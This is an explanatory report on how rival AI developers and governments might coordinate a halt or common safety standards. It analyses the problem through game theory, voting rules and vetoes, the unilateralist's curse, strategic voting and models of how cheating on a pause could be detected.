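# How rival AI developers and governments can agree to halt development or adopt common safety standards

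## The parties, the decisions they face and the rules they can use

Companies and governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) can jointly limit its development in several ways. In a coordinated halt, several developers or states together stop specified training or releases under shared conditions. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. A shared safety standard is a requirement on testing, security or release that every party to an agreement accepts. Supporters of such limits fear that developers will lose control of their systems, or that someone will use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Opponents argue that delay would sacrifice medical and economic gains and might give a rival state an advantage.

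AI executives took up activists' call for a slower pace of development in 2026. The four biggest US labs endorsed it in September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, and Anthropic and OpenAI renewed the call in November, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. How hard it is to turn this support into an agreement depends on who has to agree, on what, and by which rule.

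### Who the parties are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leading US ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. These five and the chip maker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) in September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

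No Chinese company signed. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. All four have published open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, and the companies could not recall them in a later halt. Observers disagree about how far the Chinese companies trail. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that US labs and policymakers fear that slowing alone would hand the lead to China, and that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto thought China was so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead.

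Governments make agreements with each other and laws for the companies on their territory. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans to take part in any major military decision that involves AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he called the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Earlier that week, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

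The European Union's leverage comes from access to its market. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models there, wherever they are based. The EU can therefore impose requirements on a US or Chinese developer that wants European customers, but it cannot stop that developer from training a model elsewhere.

The last group is outside evaluators, such as METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They have no say over whether a halt begins, but the other parties may need them to find out who is complying. Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). These independent assessors would have employee-like access inside each company, check its safety practices and report incidents. An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill and not on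 law has some reason to avoid offending the company.

The parties' interests are closest on limits that would not change who is ahead. Amodei ranked possible agreements between the US and its adversaries by difficulty, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). He thought a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He considered testing every model before release harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build more capable successors) harder still. This order makes sense because no company's market share depends on helping people make biological weapons, while a speed limit would restrict how quickly companies can build more capable systems, which is what they compete over.

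A limit on speed also tends to favour whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Similarly, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in a passage that Alberto quotes, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. These objections don't prove the safety argument wrong, but they explain why a developer that is behind might want different terms from the leader, or want something in return for signing.

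### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. Suppose there are five developers, A to E. A leads and owns 40% of the group's computing power. B has 25%, C has 15%, and D and E have 10% each. A to D operate under one government and E under a rival one.

Start with A and B alone. Each can halt or race. In each cell below, the first number is the value of the outcome to A and the second its value to B, from 4 (best) down to 1 (worst). This is the prisoner's dilemma:

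| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B halts, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by halting. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both halted. A promise to halt doesn't change this by itself, because each gains by breaking it.

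In the assurance game (also known as the stag hunt) the values 3 and 4 trade places:

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A would now rather halt alongside B than race past it, perhaps because A believes that the race could end in a disaster that hurts A too. Both halting and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither side gains by switching alone. A's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B halting. Halting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so halting is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, halting is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by 1 however much A trusts B.

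The more developers there are, the harder it is to assure each one that all the others will halt, even if they all want to. Suppose that one racer is enough to spoil a halt, and that A thinks each of the other four developers will halt with the same probability, independently of the rest. If that probability is 80%, the chance that all four halt is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, which is too low for A to halt, so it races. A needs to be about 84% sure of each of them before halting is the better choice.

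Developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if they would keep going even knowing that every rival had stopped, and in an assurance game if they would then stop too. Axios called their position a classic prisoner's dilemma because any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat, but that is true in both games: halting alone scores 1 in each table. In the ABC News report, Amodei said that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety, which suggests the preferences of the assurance game. But a developer that planned to race past its halted rivals would have good reason to say the same, so company statements are weak evidence of which game developers are in.

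Some parties may instead be in what game theorists call a deadlock. They prefer a joint race to a joint halt, so they will refuse to halt even if everyone else is certain to comply. Trump's opposition to global rules may be an example, and so may part of Anthropic's position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supported slowing down but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build it first. The same companies probably face an assurance game over some testing standards, a prisoner's dilemma over speed and a deadlock over a full halt.

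These situations call for different remedies. In an assurance game, the parties mostly need to know what the others are doing, so verification (the means of checking compliance) and conditional commitments (promises that bind only if named others act too) are valuable. In a prisoner's dilemma, that knowledge is not enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs with a penalty for racing or a reward for halting. In a deadlock, the only options are persuasion, side payments or compulsion.

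### Consent, and four decisions

Sovereign states can rarely compel one another to follow a rule. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Contracts between companies work in much the same way, so two developers cannot give up a third developer's right to train a model. There are two main ways to bind a party that objects. A legislature can pass a law that binds companies under its jurisdiction without their consent. States can also agree by treaty to accept later votes that go against them, as EU members have done for much of EU legislation. Each state still consents to this arrangement when it joins, and it can withdraw that consent by leaving, as the United Kingdom did.

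So if A, B, C and D vote for a halt and E votes against, E can carry on unless it promised beforehand to respect the vote or its own government forces it to stop. E is a holdout, a party that withholds consent either to stay out or to get better terms.

Agreeing to a pause involves at least four decisions, and a different rule can govern each. Each decision also has a default outcome, which is what happens if the parties don't decide.

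| Decision | Usual default outcome | Effect of one refusal under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a standard | Each developer keeps its own rules | No shared standard |
| Start a halt | Training continues | The race goes on |
| Find that someone broke the agreement | The accused counts as compliant | The accused can clear itself, if it has a vote |
| End the halt | The halt continues, unless it has an expiry date | The halt stays in force |

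The second and fourth rows have opposite effects. If starting a halt takes all five votes, the developer keenest to race decides whether it starts. If ending it also takes all five, the developer most content with the halt decides when it ends, whether because it is sincerely worried or because the halt gives it time to catch up in ways the agreement does not cover. A can foresee this, so it may refuse to start a halt that E could prolong forever, even if it would welcome a six-month stop.

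If the halt lapses after six months unless all five renew it, A risks less by joining, but any one of the five can end the halt by not renewing. The drafters of an agreement choose whether a halt continues or lapses when the parties don't agree, and under a strict voting rule that default may affect the outcome more than the vote does.

Diplomats can reverse a default with the silence procedure, in which a circulated text is adopted unless a member objects by a deadline. NATO and other bodies use it. If it were applied to breaches, an evaluator's finding would stand unless a party openly objected. A party could still block the finding, but the others would see it do so, and many governments dislike being seen as the obstacle. An accused developer would object anyway, which is a good reason to exclude it from the vote on its own case.

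### The decision rules

Unanimity requires every party to vote in favour, so even one abstention blocks a proposal. Under consensus, in the usual diplomatic sense, a proposal passes if no party formally objects, so a party that dislikes the text can let it through by staying silent.

Standards bodies use the word more loosely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define it, in Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013), as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The definition also requires an effort to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, and a note adds that consensus need not mean unanimity. If E objects, someone, usually the chair, has to judge whether the objection is sustained, whether the issue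 is substantial and whether E is important enough to count, which gives that person a good deal of power. A diplomat and a standards engineer could therefore both promise to "decide by consensus" but mean rules that give opposite results when E objects.

A simple majority is more than half of the votes cast. A qualified majority requires a larger share, and the rules often weight the votes or count them in separate groups. In a weighted majority, some parties' votes count for more than others', based on population, financial contribution or, for AI developers, perhaps computing power. A veto lets a particular party block a decision that otherwise has enough votes. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a veto on substantive matters.

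Industry bodies have mixed these elements. The Open Group, a consortium that writes information-technology standards, gives each company one vote and requires 75% of those voting, abstentions aside, under The Open Group's *Guidance on Decision-Making*. The Open Group's *Overcoming Challenges* describes an alternative, "unanimity minus two", under which a proposal can pass despite up to two dissents, so that no single member can block it. In a forum of fifty companies that is close to unanimity. Among five it allows a vote of three to two. With all five developers voting, the rules compare as follows:

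| Rule | What a proposal needs | Fewest developers that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Five votes in favour | One, by voting no or abstaining |
| Consensus (diplomatic sense) | No formal objection | One, by objecting |
| Qualified majority of 75% | Four votes in favour | Two |
| Unanimity minus two | No more than two dissents | Three |
| Simple majority | Three votes in favour | Three |
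| Two-thirds, weighted by computing power | Supporters with at least 67% of computing power | One, if it is A |

ISO and IEC use different voting rules for different kinds of document. Their working groups draft by consensus, and national standards bodies then vote. For an international standard, the ISO/IEC directives (2026) require two-thirds of the votes cast by national bodies that participate in the committee to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be negative. If only the participating bodies vote, the second condition is stricter and requires at least 75% in favour. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. A technical report, which contains no requirements, needs only a simple majority. If a final draft of a standard falls short, the committee can revise and resubmit it, publish it as a lesser document called a technical specification,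 or cancel the project.

A vote on a binding halt to AI training would constrain the losers far more than a vote on an ISO standard does. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract adopts them, so a country that loses the vote can usually ignore the result. A developer outvoted on a halt would have to stop work it wanted to continue, so it would examine the voting rule much more closely before joining the agreement.

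The weighted rule in the last row of the table gives A an effective veto, because the other four hold only 60% of the computing power and cannot reach two-thirds. B has no veto, because the others hold 75% without it. D and E can block a proposal only with help. All five would have to accept these weights before the first vote, and D and E have little reason to agree unless they get something in exchange.

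## What voting theory says about unanimity, majorities and vetoes

Before developers A to E can vote on a halt, they have to choose a voting rule. A stricter rule, which requires more of them to agree, better protects each developer from decisions it dislikes but makes every decision harder to reach. How strict the rule should be depends mainly on how much the developers want the same thing and on whether anyone can make those who are outvoted comply.

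### The cost of losing a vote and the cost of holding one

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, asked which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the votes will be about. That person faces two costs. One comes from decisions that the group takes against the person's interests. It falls as more people have to agree, and it is zero under unanimity. The other is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision, which rises as more people have to agree. The best rule has the lowest total. With made-up costs for developer D, the comparison might look like this:

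| Votes needed out of five | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching a decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Two | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Three | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Four | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Five | 0 | 15 | 15 |

D would choose the four-vote rule. If D's loss from an unrestrained race is 12 on the same scale, D would also accept a three-vote rule, but would prefer no agreement to one that requires unanimous decisions.

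The jump in the third column between four votes and five is the important part of the argument. When a proposal needs only three votes, a developer that asks for exorbitant terms gets nothing, because the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity nobody is replaceable, so each voter has an incentive to hold out for the entire gain from the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock counted the bargains that people never strike as part of this cost, and they thought it might approach infinity in large groups.

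Buchanan and Tullock still expected people to insist on something close to unanimity when a decision could take away their property or rights. If being outvoted harmed D four times as much as in the table, unanimity would have the lowest total, at 15 against 18 for the four-vote rule. A halt that leaves D's data centres idle is probably such a decision, while a duty to report test results is not, so one agreement may well need several voting rules. Buchanan and Tullock found no reason to treat a simple majority as special, and they thought 51% was not much better than 49%.

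The argument assumes that voters can't predict which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that it has little relevance to a society split into lasting blocs, one of which already has the upper hand. That is a serious problem here, because A knows that it is ahead and everyone can guess that E, which is under a rival government, will often vote against the other four. Developers would probably find a voting rule easier to accept while it was still unclear who would lead.

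### Veto players and the default outcome

A veto player is anyone whose consent is necessary to change a policy. Tsebelis (1995) argued that change is less likely when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

Suppose five developers disagree about how long a halt should last. A, whose lead a halt would preserve, wants 12 months, B wants 9, C wants 6, D wants 4 and E wants 2. Each prefers the length closest to its ideal, and if no proposal passes, there is no halt. E then accepts any halt shorter than 4 months, because 3 months, for example, is closer to 2 than zero is. Similarly, D accepts anything under 8 months and C anything under 12. Unanimity therefore allows only halts of less than 4 months, while a four-vote rule allows less than 8 and a simple majority less than 12.

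Under unanimity, a sixth developer that wanted 3 months would change nothing, because E is already more reluctant, but one that wanted 1 month would cut the limit to 2 months. The number of vetoes therefore matters less than the position of the most reluctant party.

These limits show which halts could pass, and who has the right to make proposals helps determine which one does. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes a proposer whose offer voters can only accept or reject. If A is the proposer and needs three votes, it can get a halt of just under 12 months. C would prefer 6 months but votes yes because the alternative is no halt. If the default were a 4-month halt, C would reject anything longer than 8 months. If the default were 6 months, C would already have its ideal, and A could not get a longer halt.

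The proposer therefore gains power when the default is bad for the deciding voter. A default also strengthens whoever likes it. Under a unanimity rule, if the default is no halt, E loses little when talks fail, so the others have to offer it something it likes. If the default is a 4-month halt, E needs the others' consent to shorten it. The World Trade Organization changed the default for its dispute rulings in this way, so that they stand unless every member agrees to reject them.

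Oregon school budgets provide evidence that defaults work as the theory predicts. Until 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed budget often fell back to very low spending or none. From 1987 to 1990, it could fall back to at least the previous year's nominal spending. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this safety net sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with drastic cuts.

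A better default may offer less protection if the proposer can keep making new offers. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) modelled a proposer who makes a series of offers, each tailored to the policy in place after the last vote. The proposer ends up with its favourite outcome whatever the initial default was, even though the voters anticipate its later offers. The result requires a wide range of possible policies, which an AI agreement would probably have, since its terms could include the length of a halt, exemptions, computing limits and payments. Developers who worry about A's influence should therefore consider who may propose and how often, as well as the default.

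### The chance of agreement and the chance of error

Suppose each of the five developers consents to a proposed halt with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all five consent is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The probability that at least four consent is 92%, and that at least three consent is 99%. With ten developers, the probability of unanimity would fall to 35%.

In practice, the parties' decisions are not independent. If A to D always voted together, perhaps because their government told them how to vote, unanimity would succeed 81% of the time. The voting rule can also change how likely each party is to consent. E might consent readily under a four-vote rule, when the others could proceed without it, but hold out for better terms under unanimity. The 59% estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

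A rule that makes halts easy to start will also cause some unnecessary ones. Suppose the developers regularly review the most advanced models and each votes on its own evidence. Each developer recognizes a dangerous model with probability 0.6 and raises a false alarm about a safe one with probability 0.05. Their errors are again independent.

| Alarms needed to start a halt | Dangerous models that lead to a halt | Safe models that lead to a halt |
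|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 23% |
| Two | 91% | 2.3% |
| Three | 68% | 0.1% |
| Four | 34% | Below 0.01% |
| Five | 8% | Practically none |

Requiring a unanimous vote to halt almost never stops a safe model, but it misses 92% of the dangerous ones. Halting on a single alarm catches nearly all the dangerous models, but if one model in a hundred is dangerous, it also causes about 22 needless halts for each necessary one. Requiring two alarms would reduce that to between two and three needless halts.

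The best threshold depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a needless halt. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, the two-alarm rule is best when missing a danger is between about 9 and 260 times as bad as halting needlessly. Below that range it is better to require three or more alarms, and above it one is enough. People who disagree about the rule may therefore be disagreeing about how bad the danger is.

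The developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because they use similar methods and may rely on the same outside tests. Suppose that 30% of dangers cannot be detected by any existing test, and that each developer catches 86% of the rest. Each developer still catches 60% of all dangers, but the single-alarm rule now catches only 70%, while the three-alarm rule stays at 68% and unanimity rises to 32%. Adding voters doesn't help catch dangers that none of them can detect, so a new kind of test may help more than a looser rule.

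Developers may also misreport what they find. A developer that wants to keep training can stay quiet about a danger, and one that is behind can raise a false alarm to slow the leader down. This is a good reason not to let any single developer start a long halt.

### Different rules for starting and ending a halt

A needless halt of a month does much less harm than one of two years, so a level of alarm that justifies the shorter halt may not justify the longer one. The developers also know more after a month of investigation than at the start. Both points favour a low threshold for a short halt and a higher one for extending it.

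Suppose there are five developers, and a one-month halt begins when any two of them raise an alarm. The halt lapses unless three vote to extend it. If investigation during the month raises each developer's chance of recognising a real danger from 0.6 to 0.9, at least three will recognise it 99% of the time. The two steps together catch about 90% of dangers, and hardly any safe model faces a long halt. If the developers learn nothing during the month, the two steps catch only 62% of dangers.

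A halt with no expiry date needs a vote to end it. If two of five developers can start a halt and three can end it, the three who opposed it can cancel it immediately, and the other two can start it again. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, note the same risk of endless reversals when half of the members can change the status quo and the other half can change it back. To prevent this, the votes needed to start a halt and the votes needed to end it must add up to more than five. If two votes can start a halt, ending it should require four.

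Requiring four votes to end a halt protects against ending it too early. If the danger remains and the developers are no better at seeing it than before, they mistakenly end the halt 9% of the time under a four-vote rule, compared with 32% under a three-vote rule. But the four-vote rule also lets D and E together prolong a halt that is helping them catch up. Requiring unanimity both to start and to end a halt works poorly. The developers halt in response to 8% of dangers and, once the danger has gone, fail to end the halt in 23% of votes, even if everyone votes honestly.

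### The unilateralist's curse

Without any agreement, each developer decides for itself whether to train or release a model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this can go wrong even if every developer cares only about the common good. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the member with the most favourable estimate of its value is most likely to act, so the group acts more often than it should.

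In the example above, each of the five developers misses a real danger with probability 0.4. If well-meaning developers decide separately, all five stop only 8% of the time, and at least one carries on the other 92%. A unanimous vote to halt has the same 8% chance of passing if each developer votes on its own evidence, so a unanimity rule would stop no more dangerous models than separate decisions would.

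*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares that curse with the winner's curse in auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this and bids lower. Similarly, a developer about to release a model that all its rivals consider dangerous should ask why they disagree.

Bostrom and his colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, which would discourage members of a group from acting alone. The EA Forum entry on the unilateralist's curse lists three ways to follow it: a group decision procedure, discussion before acting, or a norm of deferring to the others. But deference is harder to sustain among commercial rivals than in the model, because they don't care only about the common good and a developer that defers may lose customers to one that does not.

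*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, because people who acted against the consensus of their time have often been right. It quotes Bostrom and his colleagues conceding much of this point. The objection is strongest where others can undo a mistake, so it is weaker for an open-weight release, which nobody can recall.

The curse can also lead to too much caution. If any one developer can halt all the others, the most nervous of the five decides, which causes the 23% of needless halts. The curse is therefore an argument against letting one party act for everyone, whichever action that party prefers.

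### Why unanimity can produce both kinds of error

So far each developer has voted on its own evidence, but a strategic voter might not. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) examined juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the result only if all the other jurors vote to convict. In that case the others have presumably seen evidence of guilt, so a juror whose own evidence suggests innocence may reasonably vote to convict too. If all jurors reason this way, each guilty vote reveals less about what that juror saw. Juries that must be unanimous can then convict many innocent people as well as acquit many guilty ones, and a larger jury can make a false conviction more likely.

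The same reasoning applies to a unanimous vote to start a halt. Suppose that a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that halting a safe model is as bad as failing to halt a dangerous one. C has noticed nothing wrong, but its vote matters only if the other four want a halt. If each of them has seen a warning, the odds are about 8,700 to 1 that the model is dangerous, so C should vote for the halt.

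The other developers can reason in the same way, which makes their votes weaker evidence for C. In equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing its behaviour alone, those that have seen no evidence of danger still vote for a halt 69% of the time. Unanimity then catches 52% of dangers instead of 8%, but it also halts 18% of safe models. Under the two-vote rule, each developer does best by voting on its own evidence, so the rule still catches 91% of dangers and halts 2.3% of safe models.

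*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that people do vote this way in the laboratory, at least in part. But jurors and diplomats also talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) showed that honest voting can be an equilibrium when jurors can communicate or when a mistrial is possible, and that unanimity then does better than any other rule. That defence depends on voters wanting nearly the same thing. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reported that Feddersen doubted unanimity encourages discussion as much as people had assumed. The defence is hard to apply to developers who want different outcomes and keep their test results secret.

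### Separating a no from a veto

One problem with unanimity is that a voter with a mild doubt must either hide it or block the proposal. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) considers a rule that lets each voter consent, dissent or veto. A proposal passes if enough voters consent and nobody vetoes it. A doubtful voter can then dissent without stopping the others, while a voter whose essential interests are at stake can still veto the proposal.

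An example with three voters illustrates the difference between unanimity and majority rule with a veto. Each voter has private evidence that is right two-thirds of the time. When all three want the same thing, solving the example gives a correct choice about 65% of the time under unanimity and 74% under majority rule with a veto, which is the most the evidence allows. Unanimity achieves about 88% of that maximum.

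Now suppose that each of the five developers has a 10% chance of being determined to race and so vetoing every halt. There is a 59% chance that none of them is determined to race, as in the consent example. In that case, the two-vote rule catches 91% of dangers and unanimity catches 52%. Overall, the two-vote rule with a veto catches 54% of dangers and unanimity catches 30%. The two-vote rule with a veto also halts about 1% of safe models, compared with 10% under unanimity.

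For the same reason, if A always wants to race, it will veto every halt under both the veto rule and unanimity. Bouton and colleagues limited their argument to groups whose members have some common interest, need unanimous acceptance, and can't simply tell each other the truth in time. They also found a second equilibrium, which they thought less likely, in which voters use their vetoes much as they would under unanimity and the veto rule loses its advantage. They showed that consensus is no better than unanimity if voters can only object or stay silent, because both rules then give voters the same choice.

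With no veto, the group would catch 86% of dangers in this example, because a single racer could no longer block a halt. But that figure assumes the outvoted developers stop.

### When nobody can enforce the result

*Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006; set out in detail in the 2003 working paper) models an organization in which nobody can force members to comply with a vote. Members vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part. An outvoted member complies only if future cooperation is worth more to it than what it would gain by defecting now.

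Suppose a successful halt is worth 10 to each of five developers. Halting costs a developer 4 if the timing suits it and 18 if it doesn't, so a developer in favour gains 6 and one against loses 8. When three are in favour and two against, the group gains 18 and loses 16, so a simple majority is the most efficient rule. If each developer favours a given halt with probability 0.9, each gains an average of 4.6 per vote under majority rule and 3.5 under unanimity.

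But an outvoted developer can avoid its loss of 8 by continuing to train, although cooperation then ends for good. Whether that prospect deters the developer depends on its discount factor, *δ*, the weight it gives the next vote relative to the current one. All future votes under majority rule are worth 4.6 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) to it today, which exceeds 8 only if *δ* is above about 0.63. Below that, the developer defects, majority rule collapses, and unanimity is the best rule left, because under it nobody has to act against its own interests.

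In this model, developers lose votes less often under a four-vote rule than under the most efficient majority rule, but a developer that loses has more reason to defect. It still gains 8 by defecting, and the future cooperation it would give up is worth less. Maggi and Morelli therefore found that members should use either the most efficient majority rule or unanimity.

The discount factor *δ* includes the chance that a member will still be taking part at the next vote. If a developer believes that someone may soon win the race, it has little reason to protect its reputation for later votes. Frequent votes give it more reason to do so, because the next one comes sooner. High stakes also favour unanimity. If an outvoted developer would lose 16 instead of 8 from an unusually important halt, majority rule would require *δ* to be above about 0.78. This may help explain why the EU decides most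 matters by majority but foreign policy and the admission of new members by unanimity.

More surprisingly, members with similar preferences can more easily sustain majority rule, even though unanimity would also hinder them less than it would others. They gain more from cooperating, so each has more to lose by defecting. Payments to outvoted members also make majority rule easier to sustain, unless *δ* is very low. In the model, a growing organisation can move from unanimity to majority rule but never back, which fits the history of the EU and ISO.

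The forum post *lit review of some international organisations* summarises a study by Blake and Payton of about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Unanimity was more common in small organisations and in those that deal with security. Both patterns are consistent with the model, but also with other explanations.

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for an AI halt. It treats members as equals who can't predict their future interests, and A and E are not equals. Maggi and Morelli suggested, without working it out, that if members are unequal, it might be best to give a veto only to the most powerful, since they have the least to lose if the organisation collapses. The model also assumes that members who stay out get none of the benefits. But a halt that reduces the risk of disaster would protect E even if E kept training, which makes staying out more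 attractive.

Another weakness is that the threat to punish a violation by ending cooperation for good is hard to believe, because the remaining members would want to start again. Maggi and Morelli proposed expulsion as an alternative, and in their model it does the other members little harm. But an expelled developer would be free to race, and if one racer is enough to spoil a halt, expelling it would harm everyone who stays.

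They also considered joint actions that can succeed without every member. When members don't value the future enough to accept majority decisions, the best rule for these actions is to let those who voted yes go ahead without the rest, provided there are enough of them to benefit. For A to D, this works only if they would be better off halting while E continues to train.

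## When a promise to pause holds: conditional commitments and enforcement in theory

If no court or government can enforce a promise to pause, a developer will keep it only if breaking it would leave the developer worse off. Whether it would be worse off depends on how soon the other parties would notice and whether they would then carry out their threats. Economists and political scientists have studied both questions, often with arms races and climate treaties in mind.

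### How rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams make no promises. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

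Suppose none of *n* teams knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it already has a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. Gain and loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) exceeds 1. Safety is therefore lower when there are more teams or more enmity, and higher when *μ* is large, because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

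The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when teams know more:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

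In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the race.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are likely to decide the race. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, and rivals who are close gain little by cutting corners. In their main example, public and private knowledge are equally risky when a lead of 0.1 in score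 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but kept the real number secret, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. When the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, the United States already had 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. In contrast, the public launch of Sputnik revealed that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States sped up. Because the researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, the cases do not test it.

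Both models are about knowing how capable a rival is, which is different from knowing whether it is keeping a promise. An evaluator could confirm that a developer is within an agreed limit without revealing how close that developer is to the leader. If small leads are decisive, this may be safer than publishing every developer's test scores.

### How quickly others must discover cheating

Teams in these models choose their safety level once, so they can't punish each other later. Suppose instead that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every month. Each gets *R* a month while both hold back and *P* while both race. A developer that races secretly while the other holds back gets *T*. The discount factor *d* is the weight of next month's payoff relative to this month's, like *δ* in the voting example.

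If both hold back for good, A's total is *R*/(1 − *d*). If A cheats and B finds out after *L* months, A gets *T* for *L* months and *P* from then on:

*T*(1 − *d*ᴸ)/(1 − *d*) + *Pd*ᴸ/(1 − *d*)

Holding back is at least as good for A if *R* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*ᴸ) + *Pd*ᴸ, which rearranges to:

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 10, *R* = 6 and *P* = 2, the right-hand side is one half. If *d* is 0.9, then *d*⁶ is 0.53 and *d*⁷ is 0.48, so B has to discover the cheating within six months. If there is also a 5% chance each month that someone wins the race outright, *d* falls to about 0.86 and the limit drops to four months. If *d* stays at 0.9 but secret racing is worth 20 a month, the limit is two months. An agreement that works today could therefore fail later under the same terms if AI systems speed up research and make a secret lead more valuable.

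Inspections can deter A even if they are not certain to catch it by a fixed date. With the original numbers, a constant chance of about 11% of catching A in each month that it cheats is enough. If A cheated, inspectors would take nine months on average to catch it, but A would risk losing the agreement almost immediately.

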